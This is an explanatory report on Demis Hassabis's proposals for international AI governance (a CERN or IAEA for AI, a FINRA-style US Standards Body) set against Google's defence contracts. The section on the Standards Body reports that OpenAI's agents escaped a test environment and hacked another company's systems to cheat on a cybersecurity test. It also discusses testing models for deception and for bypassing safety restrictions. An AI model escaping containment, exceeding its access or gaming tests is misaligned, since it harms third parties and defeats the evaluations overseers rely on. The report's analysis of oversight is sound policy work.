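# Google DeepMind's proposals for international AI governance and Google's national-security work

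## Background: Google DeepMind, its leaders and its parent company

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, based in London. It develops Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and the AI answers in its search engine. Its co-founder, Demis Hassabis, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for his work on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structures of proteins. Since 2023 he has argued that the most advanced AI requires new international institutions, and has named CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as templates. In July 2026 he proposed a US-led Standards Body to test the most capable models.

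Google's work for armed forces and security agencies grew over the same period. In February 2025 the company removed a public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance that breaks international norms, and in April 2026 it agreed to supply Gemini for classified work by the US military. How much these decisions count against the calls for cooperation depends partly on who at Google made them and whether Hassabis speaks for the company when he asks for an international body.

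CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern together. The IAEA, in Vienna, is an intergovernmental agency that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

### AGI and frontier models

Researchers disagree about what counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under Hassabis's demanding definition, AGI is an AI system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. He used the same definition in a September 2026 essay with Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind and now its Chief AGI Scientist, and James Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the three wrote that today's systems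 still fail at some basic tasks and that they expect those gaps to close soon. Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved.

Under this definition, a system that outperforms specialists in mathematics or programming is still not AGI if it lacks even one human capability. Hassabis's proposals for AGI therefore concern a system that he says nobody has built yet, while Google's military contracts concern models it sells now.

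A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds one, as Google DeepMind does. Hassabis would use a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, to decide which models count as frontier models, and would exclude the weaker models of start-ups and universities, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*.

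### From start-up to Google's "engine room"

Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, as Gizmodo noted. Hassabis (2023) recalled in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that many people at the time thought general AI was decades away. Google bought the company in January 2014, reportedly accepting a condition against military use of its technology. Hassabis had turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The price is usually given as about $650 million, but this is an estimate, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*.

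For nine years after the sale, Google had two AI research groups: DeepMind, which Hassabis continued to run from London, and the US-based Google Brain, which the engineer Jeff Dean had co-founded in 2011. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 caught Google off guard, according to a syndicated report on NDTV. On 20 April 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the two groups would merge into Google DeepMind. Hassabis became its chief executive and Dean its chief scientist.

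In his message to staff that day, Hassabis wrote that the new unit would work closely with Google's product divisions and needed to move faster and make decisions more simply. He also announced a scientific board, led by Koray Kavukcuoglu, to oversee the unit's research. Kavukcuoglu is a computer scientist who had joined DeepMind in its early years. By August 2026 Hassabis was calling the laboratory "the AI engine room of Google", and the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users.

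While DeepMind kept its research at a distance from Google's products, it could hope to avoid working for Google's customers too. Since the 2023 merger, its main output has been Gemini, which Google sells to businesses and governments. A decision to supply Gemini to a defence ministry is therefore a decision about DeepMind's work, whoever makes it.

### Who decides what

Alphabet is the holding company that owns Google, and Google DeepMind is a unit within Google. Pichai is chief executive of both Alphabet and Google and answers to Alphabet's board.

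Kavukcuoglu now oversees the development of Gemini, frontier AI research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for outside developers. Pichai and Hassabis described this role in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, two memos to staff that Google published in August 2026.

Google sells to governments through a part of the company separate from DeepMind. Google Cloud, whose chief executive reports to Pichai, rents out computing power and sells access to Gemini. Google Public Sector, a subsidiary set up in 2022, sells those services to federal, state and local government in the United States. Pichai's list of Kavukcuoglu's duties includes neither business. DeepMind's researchers can object to a defence contract, but nothing in that list makes the sale depend on their consent.

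Pichai is responsible for company-wide policy. In 2018 he published Google's AI Principles, the company's rules for its AI work, under his own name. Hassabis and Manyika signed the February 2025 post that announced the rewritten version. By signing, Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, publicly supported a change that applied to all of Google. His signature does not show who proposed the change or whether he could have stopped it.

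### The change of August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and become its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took over operations as senior vice president and reports to Pichai. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu did not receive the title of chief executive.

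Pichai and Hassabis described the new post of chair as an advisory one. Hassabis was to work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters", advise Kavukcuoglu and the laboratory's other leaders, and spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, which he continues to lead. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Hassabis would have few direct reports, according to NDTV.

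Hassabis said his reason was that AGI was near, and wrote that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai added that Hassabis already spent much of his time on outside engagements, and that the two had long discussed such a role.

The laboratory was also in commercial difficulty. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed its planned June launch. Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Gemini, had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had left for Anthropic. Dean's departure with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop became public on the same day as Hassabis's change of role. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Alphabet did not explain the moves or their timing, and Google did not attribute the change to delayed models. Some outsiders did see a link, including Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription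 service Every. He wrote that Google needed to catch up in coding, while Hassabis cared more about other research directions, such as world models (systems that learn to simulate an environment). His explanation is a guess, though it fits the timing.

The change may have moved less power than the titles suggest. Peers wrote in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the news "doesn't mean much" because Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory from day to day. Kavukcuoglu's earlier roles support this. He had led the scientific board since the merger, and in June 2025 Pichai made him Google's chief AI architect, reporting directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). He also remained DeepMind's chief technology officer, so for more than a year he answered to both Hassabis and Hassabis's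 superior, Pichai.

Others had probably taken over much of the daily management from Hassabis before August, but the post of chief executive still gave him some authority over the laboratory's direction. Now that he is its chair, anyone at Google who went against him on that direction would be declining advice rather than overriding the laboratory's chief executive.

### Whose view Hassabis represents

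Hassabis published the July 2026 proposal as an essay on Substack, a newsletter platform, and Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) described it as a "personal manifesto". But he was hardly acting as a private citizen. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026), he had already discussed the idea with the White House, European officials and rival laboratories, and he hoped to launch the body by the end of the year. Officials who met him would have had reason to think that, as chief executive of a frontier lab, he could secure its cooperation.

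Since August Hassabis has been less able to promise that, because other people run the laboratory, but his advocacy is now closer to being his job. Pichai wrote that he wanted Hassabis to give his full attention to "actively shaping the future of AGI", and called the work "vitally important to Alphabet and humanity". Alphabet has endorsed this work without adopting his conclusions.

The DeepMind Institute, which opened on 16 September 2026, works on similar terms. It publishes essays on AGI by researchers inside and outside Google. Its directors are Hassabis, Legg and Manyika, and Legg is also managing editor. Constantin reported that, under the institute's stated policy, the essays "should not be read as Google's official view". In interviews at the launch, the directors leaned towards international cooperation. Manyika said he did not know how to think about safety "on a country-by-country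 basis" (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). He is a Google executive and had signed the February 2025 post with Hassabis. The disclaimer covers essays, not interviews, so his remarks reflect Google's position slightly more than the essays do, but they don't commit the company to anything either.

In September Legg told the Financial Times that a call by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to slow the release of frontier models was "worth considering". Kavukcuoglu later told the same newspaper that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The remarks do not strictly contradict each other, since a company can consider slowing down and still want to lead. But Kavukcuoglu's remark is a better guide to Google's next release, because he is in charge of building it.

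When Dean left, he told the New York Times that working outside a public company let his team make choices that were not purely in the company's financial interest, Nolan reported. Hassabis still works inside a public company. He can argue for rules that would cost Alphabet money, but his arguments don't bind Alphabet to follow them.

Hassabis's essays and interviews are therefore best read as his own views, though he has access to Pichai and a mandate to speak about AGI. Policy posts on Google's site, including the one he co-signed in February 2025, state the company's position, and contracts are actions of the company. Later reports show no further change in who runs the laboratory. Mathur still described Kavukcuoglu as its head on 30 November 2026.

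### Timeline

| Date | Governance proposals | Security work |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | | Google buys DeepMind, reportedly accepting a condition against military use |
| June 2018 | | Google publishes its AI Principles, including the pledge on weapons and surveillance |
| December 2022 | | The Pentagon chooses Google as one of four suppliers under a joint cloud contract |
| May 2023 | Hassabis signs a public statement that calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | |
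| October 2023 | Hassabis suggests international AI bodies modelled on CERN and the IAEA | |
| February 2025 | | Google removes the pledge |
| July 2025 | | The Pentagon awards Google an AI contract worth up to $200 million |
| December 2025 | | The Pentagon gives its staff access to Gemini for unclassified work |
| April 2026 | | Google agrees to supply Gemini for classified work |
| 14 July 2026 | Hassabis proposes a US-led Standards Body | |
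| 16 September 2026 | Hassabis, Legg and Manyika open the DeepMind Institute for debate on AGI | |

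## What CERN and the IAEA do, and what Hassabis asked for

In October 2023, shortly before the UK government's summit on AI safety, Hassabis told the Guardian that the world should treat the risk from AI as seriously as climate change. He argued that governments had taken too long to coordinate on climate and could not risk the same delay again. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, he wanted governments to begin with a counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body in which scientists assess climate research for governments. He also wanted an equivalent of CERN for research on AI safety, and an equivalent of the IAEA.

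### From a safety laboratory to the last steps to AGI

By August 2024 Hassabis was asking for a more ambitious CERN. In *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* (2024), an episode of Google DeepMind's own podcast on Metacast, he told the mathematician Hannah Fry that a "CERN for AI" was still the best path for the final few years of the AGI project. Countries would cooperate to build AGI on designs that researchers had shown to be safe, and afterwards different countries and people could have their own AGIs. He was more cautious about ordinary regulation. He would update existing rules in fields such as health and transport, test frontier models, and wait a year or two before adding new ones, because rules written five years earlier would have addressed a different technology.

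A safety laboratory can work alongside competing companies that lend it their models. A centre that takes the last steps to AGI would have to take over at least some of the companies' own development work. Google and its rivals would therefore have to give up much more under the second proposal, including the work they value most.

Hassabis was gloomier about governments in his 2025 interviews. In February, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, he said that rules on AI only work when most nations agree to them, and that cooperation seemed to be getting harder. The United States and the United Kingdom had just refused to sign the summit's communiqué, which critics already thought too weak. He said any rules had "to be international" because nations would otherwise compete. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) noted that he had no specific plan for achieving this, beyond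 involving governments, companies, academics and civil society.

He was a little more precise in April, when he told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that international standards should cover how developers build AI systems, what designs and goals they give them, and how people deploy and use them. He said this was the question that kept him up at night, and that companies and researchers would have to cooperate as well as countries. In June he still called for more cooperation but conceded that it was "difficult" in "today's geopolitical context", according to AFP's *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025).

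In July 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Hassabis whether states would start a new version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme that built the atomic bomb. Hassabis hoped not, and called the idea "very dangerous". He preferred "something more collaborative if needed, more like a CERN project", in which the world's best researchers would complete the final steps carefully before anyone deployed the result. He also suggested that scientists should keep in touch even while governments were not cooperating. He added that preventing misuse might require at least China and the United States to agree on "some basic standards" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*).

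### The conditional pause

In January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis in Davos whether he would support a pause in AI development if every other company and country joined it. "I think so," he answered. He then brought up CERN again, saying he had always dreamed that, as AGI came close, the best minds would do the final steps together in "a very rigorous scientific way". Philosophers, social scientists and economists would help in that effort by deciding with them what society wanted from the technology.

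Advocates of AI safety welcomed the answer, but Hassabis's condition is very hard to meet, because it would fail if even one laboratory kept working. Someone would also have to check that every laboratory had stopped, so a pause on his terms would need something like the IAEA to exist first. He was answering a hypothetical question and did not commit himself or Google to seeking such a pause. His answer does show that, unlike some of his competitors' supporters, he doesn't regard a pause as wrong in principle.

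In 2025 Hassabis hoped that the world would "end up with" a CERN-like project. In 2026 he said that AGI would ideally have been built in a CERN-like setting, which sounds more like regret than a plan. But he had not given up on cooperation. That April he told Fortune that getting AGI "safely over the line for humanity" mattered more than the commercial race and that he would try, though it would be "very hard" in the current geopolitical environment. Three months later he proposed a US-led standards body, as Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported.

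### What he leaves open

In all these interviews, Hassabis holds that AGI will affect every country, that the last stage of its development needs unusual care, and that scientists should lead it. His view that scientists should lead probably explains why he has brought up CERN much more often than the IAEA. When Hassabis and Manyika (2026) discussed responsible AI in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis explained it in terms of the scientific method, which he contrasted with a "hacker mentality" of building first and asking questions later. No international body came up in that conversation.

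He has said much less about how the joint project would work. He has said that "the best minds in the world" would staff it, but not which states would be members, who would pay, or whether the project could order a company outside it to stop. China's place is also unclear. He wants China to agree to basic standards, but he also told Perrigo that Google's work on cyber defence and biosecurity was "very important for the West". These views are compatible, since a government might sign safety standards with China and still refuse to give Chinese engineers access to its best models.

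It is also unclear when the joint work would begin. Hassabis has proposed demanding tests for AGI, such as training a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A test like this would show that AGI had arrived, but researchers would need to recognise the stage before AGI in order to work together on the final steps. Competing companies would have commercial reasons to disagree about whether they had reached that stage.

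### How CERN works

CERN was created by a treaty, the Convention that twelve European states signed in 1953 and that took effect in 1954. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, points out that this status gives CERN legal privileges and direct government funding, which make it less vulnerable to political pressure than a national laboratory. Governments could write a similar treaty for AI, but private companies own the leading models and employ the people who know how to build them, so each government would have to persuade or compel its own companies to take part. CERN's founding states didn't have this problem, because no company in 1953 was trying to sell the products of a particle accelerator.

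CERN's members pay in proportion to their national income. Its annual budget is somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs, and an AI centre would cost far more. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, estimated in 2024 that a European version would need €30–35 billion over its first three years. CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025, repeated the estimate and noted that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year. CFG argued that new training methods had made money less decisive, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Even so, a centre with a fraction of one company's budget would struggle to take the last steps to AGI before the companies did, unless those companies contributed their own computing power.

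Each member state has two delegates on CERN's Council, usually one from government and one scientist, but only one vote. The Council takes most ordinary decisions by simple majority. Equal voting has suited a group of European states, none of which could dominate the field. The United States would have less reason to accept it for AI, because it would bring most of the leading companies and countries that brought none could outvote it. CFG would avoid this problem by starting without the United States. Its first members would be EU and European Economic Area states and trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada, with lower tiers of membership for later entrants. China would not be a founding member either. The plan would build up European industry, but it would not bring the main competitors into one project.

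The comparison between CERN and an AGI project is weakest on publication. CERN's equipment corresponds roughly to AI chips, an experiment to a training run (the computation in which a model learns from data), and a physics result to the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned). CERN publishes its results, but Hassabis's version would have to keep the weights secret, even though they would be the most valuable thing it produced. Unlike a paper on the Higgs boson, published weights could be useful to terrorists, because anyone with enough chips would have a working copy of the model and nobody could recall it. Hassabis made this argument himself in the 2024 podcast. He supports open research in general, but he called releasing a model's weights a "one-way door" and expected openness to become dangerous within two to four years.

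CERN also has little trouble remaining the centre of its field, because hardly anyone else wants to build a 27-kilometre collider. By contrast, any company with enough money can buy AI chips. If governments wanted their AI centre to be the only place where anyone took the final steps, they would have to stop the same work elsewhere, which would require inspectors.

### How the IAEA checks states

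The IAEA's Statute, in force since 1957, allows the agency to inspect but requires few states to admit its inspectors. Most states that must admit them are bound by a second treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections to verify that they are complying. An IAEA for AI would need a similar promise that its inspectors could verify. Hassabis has not said what states or companies would promise not to do. Without such a promise, inspectors could only check whether states' and companies' declarations matched what they had.

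Under the agency's safeguards, a state first declares all the nuclear material it holds and gives the agency design information about the facilities that handle it. For AI, a state could declare its large data centres, the chips in them, its planned training runs above a certain size, and where companies store the weights of frontier models. Unlike uranium and plutonium, a "large training run" has no fixed physical definition. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so governments would have to lower the threshold repeatedly to cover the same risk.

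Next comes material accounting, which works much like the accounts of a warehouse. For each area of a plant, the operator adds what came in to the opening stock, subtracts what left, and compares the result with a physical count:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Some difference is normal because measurements are imprecise. The agency worries when the difference is too large for measurement error to explain, especially when it approaches a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a first bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium).

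This method suits chips fairly well, since they are physical objects with serial numbers and only a few companies make the best ones. Inspectors could also account for computation. If a data centre runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 per cent of capacity for 90 days, it performs about 3 × 10^26 operations. If the declared training runs and customer services add up to only 2 × 10^26, the operator has to explain the rest. Inspectors may find the explanation hard to check, because the same chips train models and answer users' questions.

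Accounting would not detect the theft of model weights, because copying them leaves the original in place, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the stock. An AI agency could count chips, but it would have to protect weights by controlling who can access them.

IAEA inspectors then visit to check the declarations by counting items, taking samples, and examining the seals and cameras they have left in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from the agency, and in 1997 the agency's Board approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. For instance, they can wipe surfaces in a building to look for particles of undeclared enriched uranium. A secret AI training run leaves no such particles, and although a large data centre can be identified by its power supply and cooling, from outside it looks much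 the same whether it is training a frontier model or streaming films. To tell the difference, inspectors would need access to logs or to the chips themselves, and companies would fear exposing their trade secrets.

If inspectors report a breach, the IAEA's Director General passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors, which decides whether the state has complied. The Board can draw on established measurements, although its members also have political interests. Measurements for AI are much less mature. In 2024 Hassabis listed tests for dangerous capabilities among the things the field lacked. He wanted a test for deception first, because a model that could deceive its examiners would make their other tests unreliable. A board ruling on whether a model was too dangerous would be relying on evidence that experts still dispute.

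The Board reports non-compliance to all member states and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. It can suspend its own assistance, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. The Board referred North Korea to the Council in February 2003, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear device. AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, are permanent members of the Council, and either could veto a measure against itself.

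### What the founding rules say about military work

Article II of the CERN Convention states that the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. Article II of the IAEA's Statute requires the agency to ensure, so far as it can, that its assistance is "not used in such a way as to further any military purpose".

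Neither rule would exclude a company for selling to armed forces. CERN's rule covers CERN's own work, and its members have always included states with large armies, such as France and the UK, which both have nuclear weapons. The IAEA's rule applies to help that the agency gives, requests or supervises, and several of its leading members keep their weapons programmes outside inspection. If governments copied these rules for AI, Google could join the project and keep supplying Gemini to the Pentagon.

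A rule like CERN's would restrict Google only in its work on the joint project. The project could not train a model to select targets, and Google's engineers could not do military work while seconded to it. But if the project published a better way to train models, Google could use the method in the next Gemini and sell that model to a defence ministry without breaking the rule. This problem rarely arises in particle physics because most of CERN's results have no direct military use, whereas advances in general-purpose AI would nearly always have one.

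A rule like the IAEA's would apply to the assistance wherever it was used. If Google received weights or computing power from the project, it would have to keep them out of its military products. Governments can enforce this kind of condition on a shipment of uranium because inspectors can weigh and seal it. Google would find it much harder to show that nothing it had learned in the joint project had improved the model it sold to the military. It would probably need separate teams and models, which would weaken its commercial reason for joining.

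Hassabis has not said in these interviews whether his proposed CERN for AI would exclude military work. By contrast, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, specifies a civilian project in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, where he describes a CERN for AI as a way for many countries and companies to pool their resources.

### Four bodies proposed in 2023

Three months before Hassabis spoke to the Guardian, researchers at Google DeepMind had helped develop a more detailed set of options. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, including Brundage and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, identified what international bodies would need to do about AI and grouped the tasks under four possible institutions.

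| Proposed body | What it would do | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on the opportunities and risks | IPCC | The science is immature, and governments may politicise it |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set international standards, help states to apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | IAEA, International Civil Aviation Organization | AI changes quickly, and states may not want to join |
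| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the international vaccine alliance | Wider access also helps those who would misuse it |
| AI Safety Project | Bring leading researchers together, with large resources, to work on safety | CERN, the ITER fusion project | It may draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models |

The three bodies Hassabis asked for in October 2023 correspond to the commission, the safety project and the governance organisation. He left out the collaborative, the only one of the four whose main purpose is to share the benefits with poorer countries. Ho and colleagues suggested only that the governance organisation might do monitoring under a future agreement. Their CERN-like body would study safety, as in Hassabis's first version, but it would not take over building AGI, so their paper offers little support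 for his later, larger proposal.

### Objections to a CERN for AI

Chatham House mainly worries that a CERN-like safety institute would fall behind. Companies would still control the most capable models and decide how much to tell the institute about them. Good researchers might then prefer to work for the companies. Ho and colleagues raised the related concern that safety research may go best alongside frontier development. Governments could reduce the problem by requiring companies to share safety information, as they already do in aerospace. Hassabis's later version would solve it more completely, because the frontier work itself would move to the centre. He has not explained why companies would agree to that, and his condition for a pause suggests he would not expect any of them to go first.

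Access also creates a security risk, because outside researchers may need a copy of a model to test it properly, and each copy could be stolen. Chatham House replies that some research, including work on how models function internally, may not need the newest models. A safety institute might therefore be able to do some of its work on older ones, but a centre building AGI would hold the newest model by definition. It would need to guard the model's weights against its own member states' intelligence services as well as criminals.

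Large scientific projects are often late and over budget. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped design and build CERN's Large Hadron Collider over about a decade. An AI centre could grow faster, since it could add chips in batches and start work before the last ones arrive. It would still have to compete with technology companies for those chips.

Critics also fear that the companies would run a centre that depended on their models and staff. Chatham House thinks CERN's Council offers some protection, because many governments share control and no single member can abuse its position. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council suspended Russia's observer status. But the Council has never had to stay independent of a supplier that knew far more about the work than its delegates did, and such a company could influence decisions without having a vote.

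Another objection is that if one centre succeeded in building the only AGI, whoever controlled the centre would have extraordinary power, and there would be no rival project to expose its mistakes. Hassabis's remark in 2024 that countries and individuals could later have their own AGIs partly answers this objection. But the centre would still be in control during the most dangerous period, and someone would have to decide when the design was safe enough to share. Involving philosophers and social scientists, as he suggested to Chang, would give the centre a wider range of advice but would not settle who made that decision.

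The hardest objection to answer is geopolitical. Chatham House doubts that governments could found such a body as easily now as after the Second World War, since most leading AI companies are in the United States or China. CERN's history supports this doubt more than its reputation for openness suggests. The Soviet Union was not among its founders, and in 1956 the Soviet Union and its allies set up a separate institute at Dubna, near Moscow. Two physics laboratories could study the same particles without endangering anyone, but if rival blocs each built a centre for AGI, they would be in the race that Hassabis wants to avoid.

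CERN and Dubna exchanged scientists during the Cold War, and Hassabis suggested something similar to Fridman when he said that researchers should keep in touch. Such contact could help both sides learn which designs were safe, but it would not prevent either side from taking the last steps alone.

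## The US-led Standards Body Hassabis proposed in July 2026

On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called on the United States to set up a Standards Body that would test frontier models before companies released them. The AI industry would pay most of the cost, and the federal government would oversee the work. The United States could set up the body without waiting for its rivals to sign a treaty. Hassabis argued that a commercial and geopolitical race was pushing the technology ahead of anyone's understanding of it, and that AGI was probably only a few years away.

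Hassabis had worked on the plan for months when events in Washington gave him an opportunity to propose it. In June, the Trump administration had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure, Axios reported. OpenAI, hoping to avoid a similar freeze, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Bloomberg that Google was also in talks with the government about its newest models, in an interview that the Los Angeles Times ran as *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*. He doubted that companies and officials could keep handling releases case by case. The leading laboratories therefore had a commercial reason, apart from any safety concerns, to want a standing procedure.

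### One model's path through the scheme

Under Hassabis's plan, the Standards Body would choose benchmarks, and a model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as "Frontier-class". The body would update the benchmarks regularly as AI improved. Unlike a limit on the size of training runs, this method would identify a powerful model that needed little computation to train. But benchmarks can only be run on a model that already exists, so the scheme would not control whether a company trained a model in the first place.

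Hassabis doesn't explain who would run the qualifying benchmarks. If companies ran their own, they might be tempted to report a score just under the threshold to avoid further examination. Hassabis expects companies to want to qualify, and told Axios that the frontier label would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". That may be true for a laboratory that markets its models as highly capable, but it is less likely for one that expects to fail the examination.

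A company with a Frontier-class model would become a "Frontier Lab". The Standards Body would encourage it to publish a model card (a document describing a model's abilities, tests and limits), keep strong internal cybersecurity, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.

Next, the company would voluntarily share the model with the Standards Body up to 30 days before release. Hassabis's wording makes 30 days a maximum, so a company that shared its model a week before launch would still comply. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, gave the period as "at least 30 days", which would be stricter.

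The examiners would then test how much the model could help with cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers. They would also test it as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, and look for signs of deception or attempts to bypass its safety restrictions. They would check for good practices too, such as whether the developer watermarks AI-generated images and whether people can read the model's reasoning. For tests that touch on national security, the Standards Body would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs, the Department of Energy's research centres. Some of these labs design nuclear weapons, so their staff can judge answers that civilian examiners should not see.

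At first the Standards Body would develop its tests in consultation with the laboratories. But a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, a problem known as overfitting, and the score then overstates how well the model would behave elsewhere. To prevent this, Hassabis proposes that the body build up enough expertise to write "held-out" tests, which it would keep secret from the companies. It would revise its evaluations perhaps every quarter and drop any that had become too easy. Outside auditors could help.

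Hassabis stated no consequence for a bad result during the voluntary phase. He wrote that once the testing had proved "effective and robust", a formal system "could quickly follow", and a frontier model would then have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US market. He set no date for this change, and did not say what counted as passing or who would decide that the tests were ready. Yoshua Bengio, who now leads research at the non-profit LawZero, saw the practical case for starting voluntarily but told Kahn's readers that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards.

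The company would work with the Standards Body to fix any critical weaknesses found after release. It could fix a model that runs on its own servers, but not copies of weights it had already published.

The timing of the tests leaves a larger gap. In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, its agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked into another company's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test, as CNN recounted in Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. An examination in the last month before release could not have prevented this, because the danger arose while OpenAI was still working on the model. Hassabis's recommendations on internal security would have helped, but his scheme does not make them mandatory.

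### The board, the money and the slowdown

Hassabis wrote that the board should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers let anyone download and modify their models. He told Axios that most members would be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The board would also include people from industry and government.

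He wanted industry to provide most of the money because the Standards Body would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. The US government's existing testing centre, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lacks such funding. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By November the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House wanted the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. A body with its own income would be less exposed to such neglect and pressure, although it would face pressure from the companies instead.

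Hassabis wrote that, if the situation became serious enough, the scheme could extend to "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". This is the most far-reaching power in the proposal, though it takes up only part of one sentence. A coordinator would remove one obstacle to the conditional pause he had supported in January, because no laboratory would have to stop first and hope that the others followed.

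Hassabis did not say who would order a slowdown or how anyone would verify it. Examining finished models would not show the Standards Body what companies were still training. A laboratory that never sold anything in the United States would also have little reason to obey.

American competition law is another difficulty, because competitors that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. *Китай ще ни изпревари*, an AFP story carried by a Bulgarian news site, reported that even a body created by the industry alone would need legislation to protect it from this charge. Hassabis's scheme could begin testing models without a new law, but the laboratories would take a legal risk if they used it to slow down together.

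### How FINRA works, and how far the analogy goes

Hassabis modelled the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. A predecessor began similar work in 1939, and FINRA took its present form in 2007. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules for them, inspects their businesses, and can fine, suspend or expel those who break the rules.

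The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told AFP that FINRA can write its own rules but the SEC has to approve them. Congress authorized this arrangement by law, so FINRA has public authority even though the industry funds it.

Kahn called Hassabis's idea "politically astute". The Trump administration had repeatedly rejected a licensing system for AI, and the proposed body would limit the government's role, start as a voluntary scheme and cost taxpayers little. It would also let specialists change the tests every few months, which Congress could hardly do through legislation.

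But a broker must accept FINRA regulation to stay in business, while an AI company could ignore the Standards Body throughout its voluntary phase. The legal basis also differs. According to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation and oversee it. The SEC's expertise is in financial markets, so its officials could check that the Standards Body followed its own procedures but would struggle to tell whether a test for biological risk was too easy.

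Another difference is that FINRA mostly checks what brokers have done against written rules, while the Standards Body would have to predict what people could do with a model that nobody outside the company had used. When FINRA finds that a broker has cheated a client, the client may still recover the money. A mistake by the Standards Body could be irreversible if the company then published the model's weights.

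Critics of FINRA say it favours the firms that pay for it, a problem economists call regulatory capture. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of putting brokerages ahead of investors, Kahn wrote, and whistleblowers have said it did little about problem brokers at large firms. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were too low and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply.

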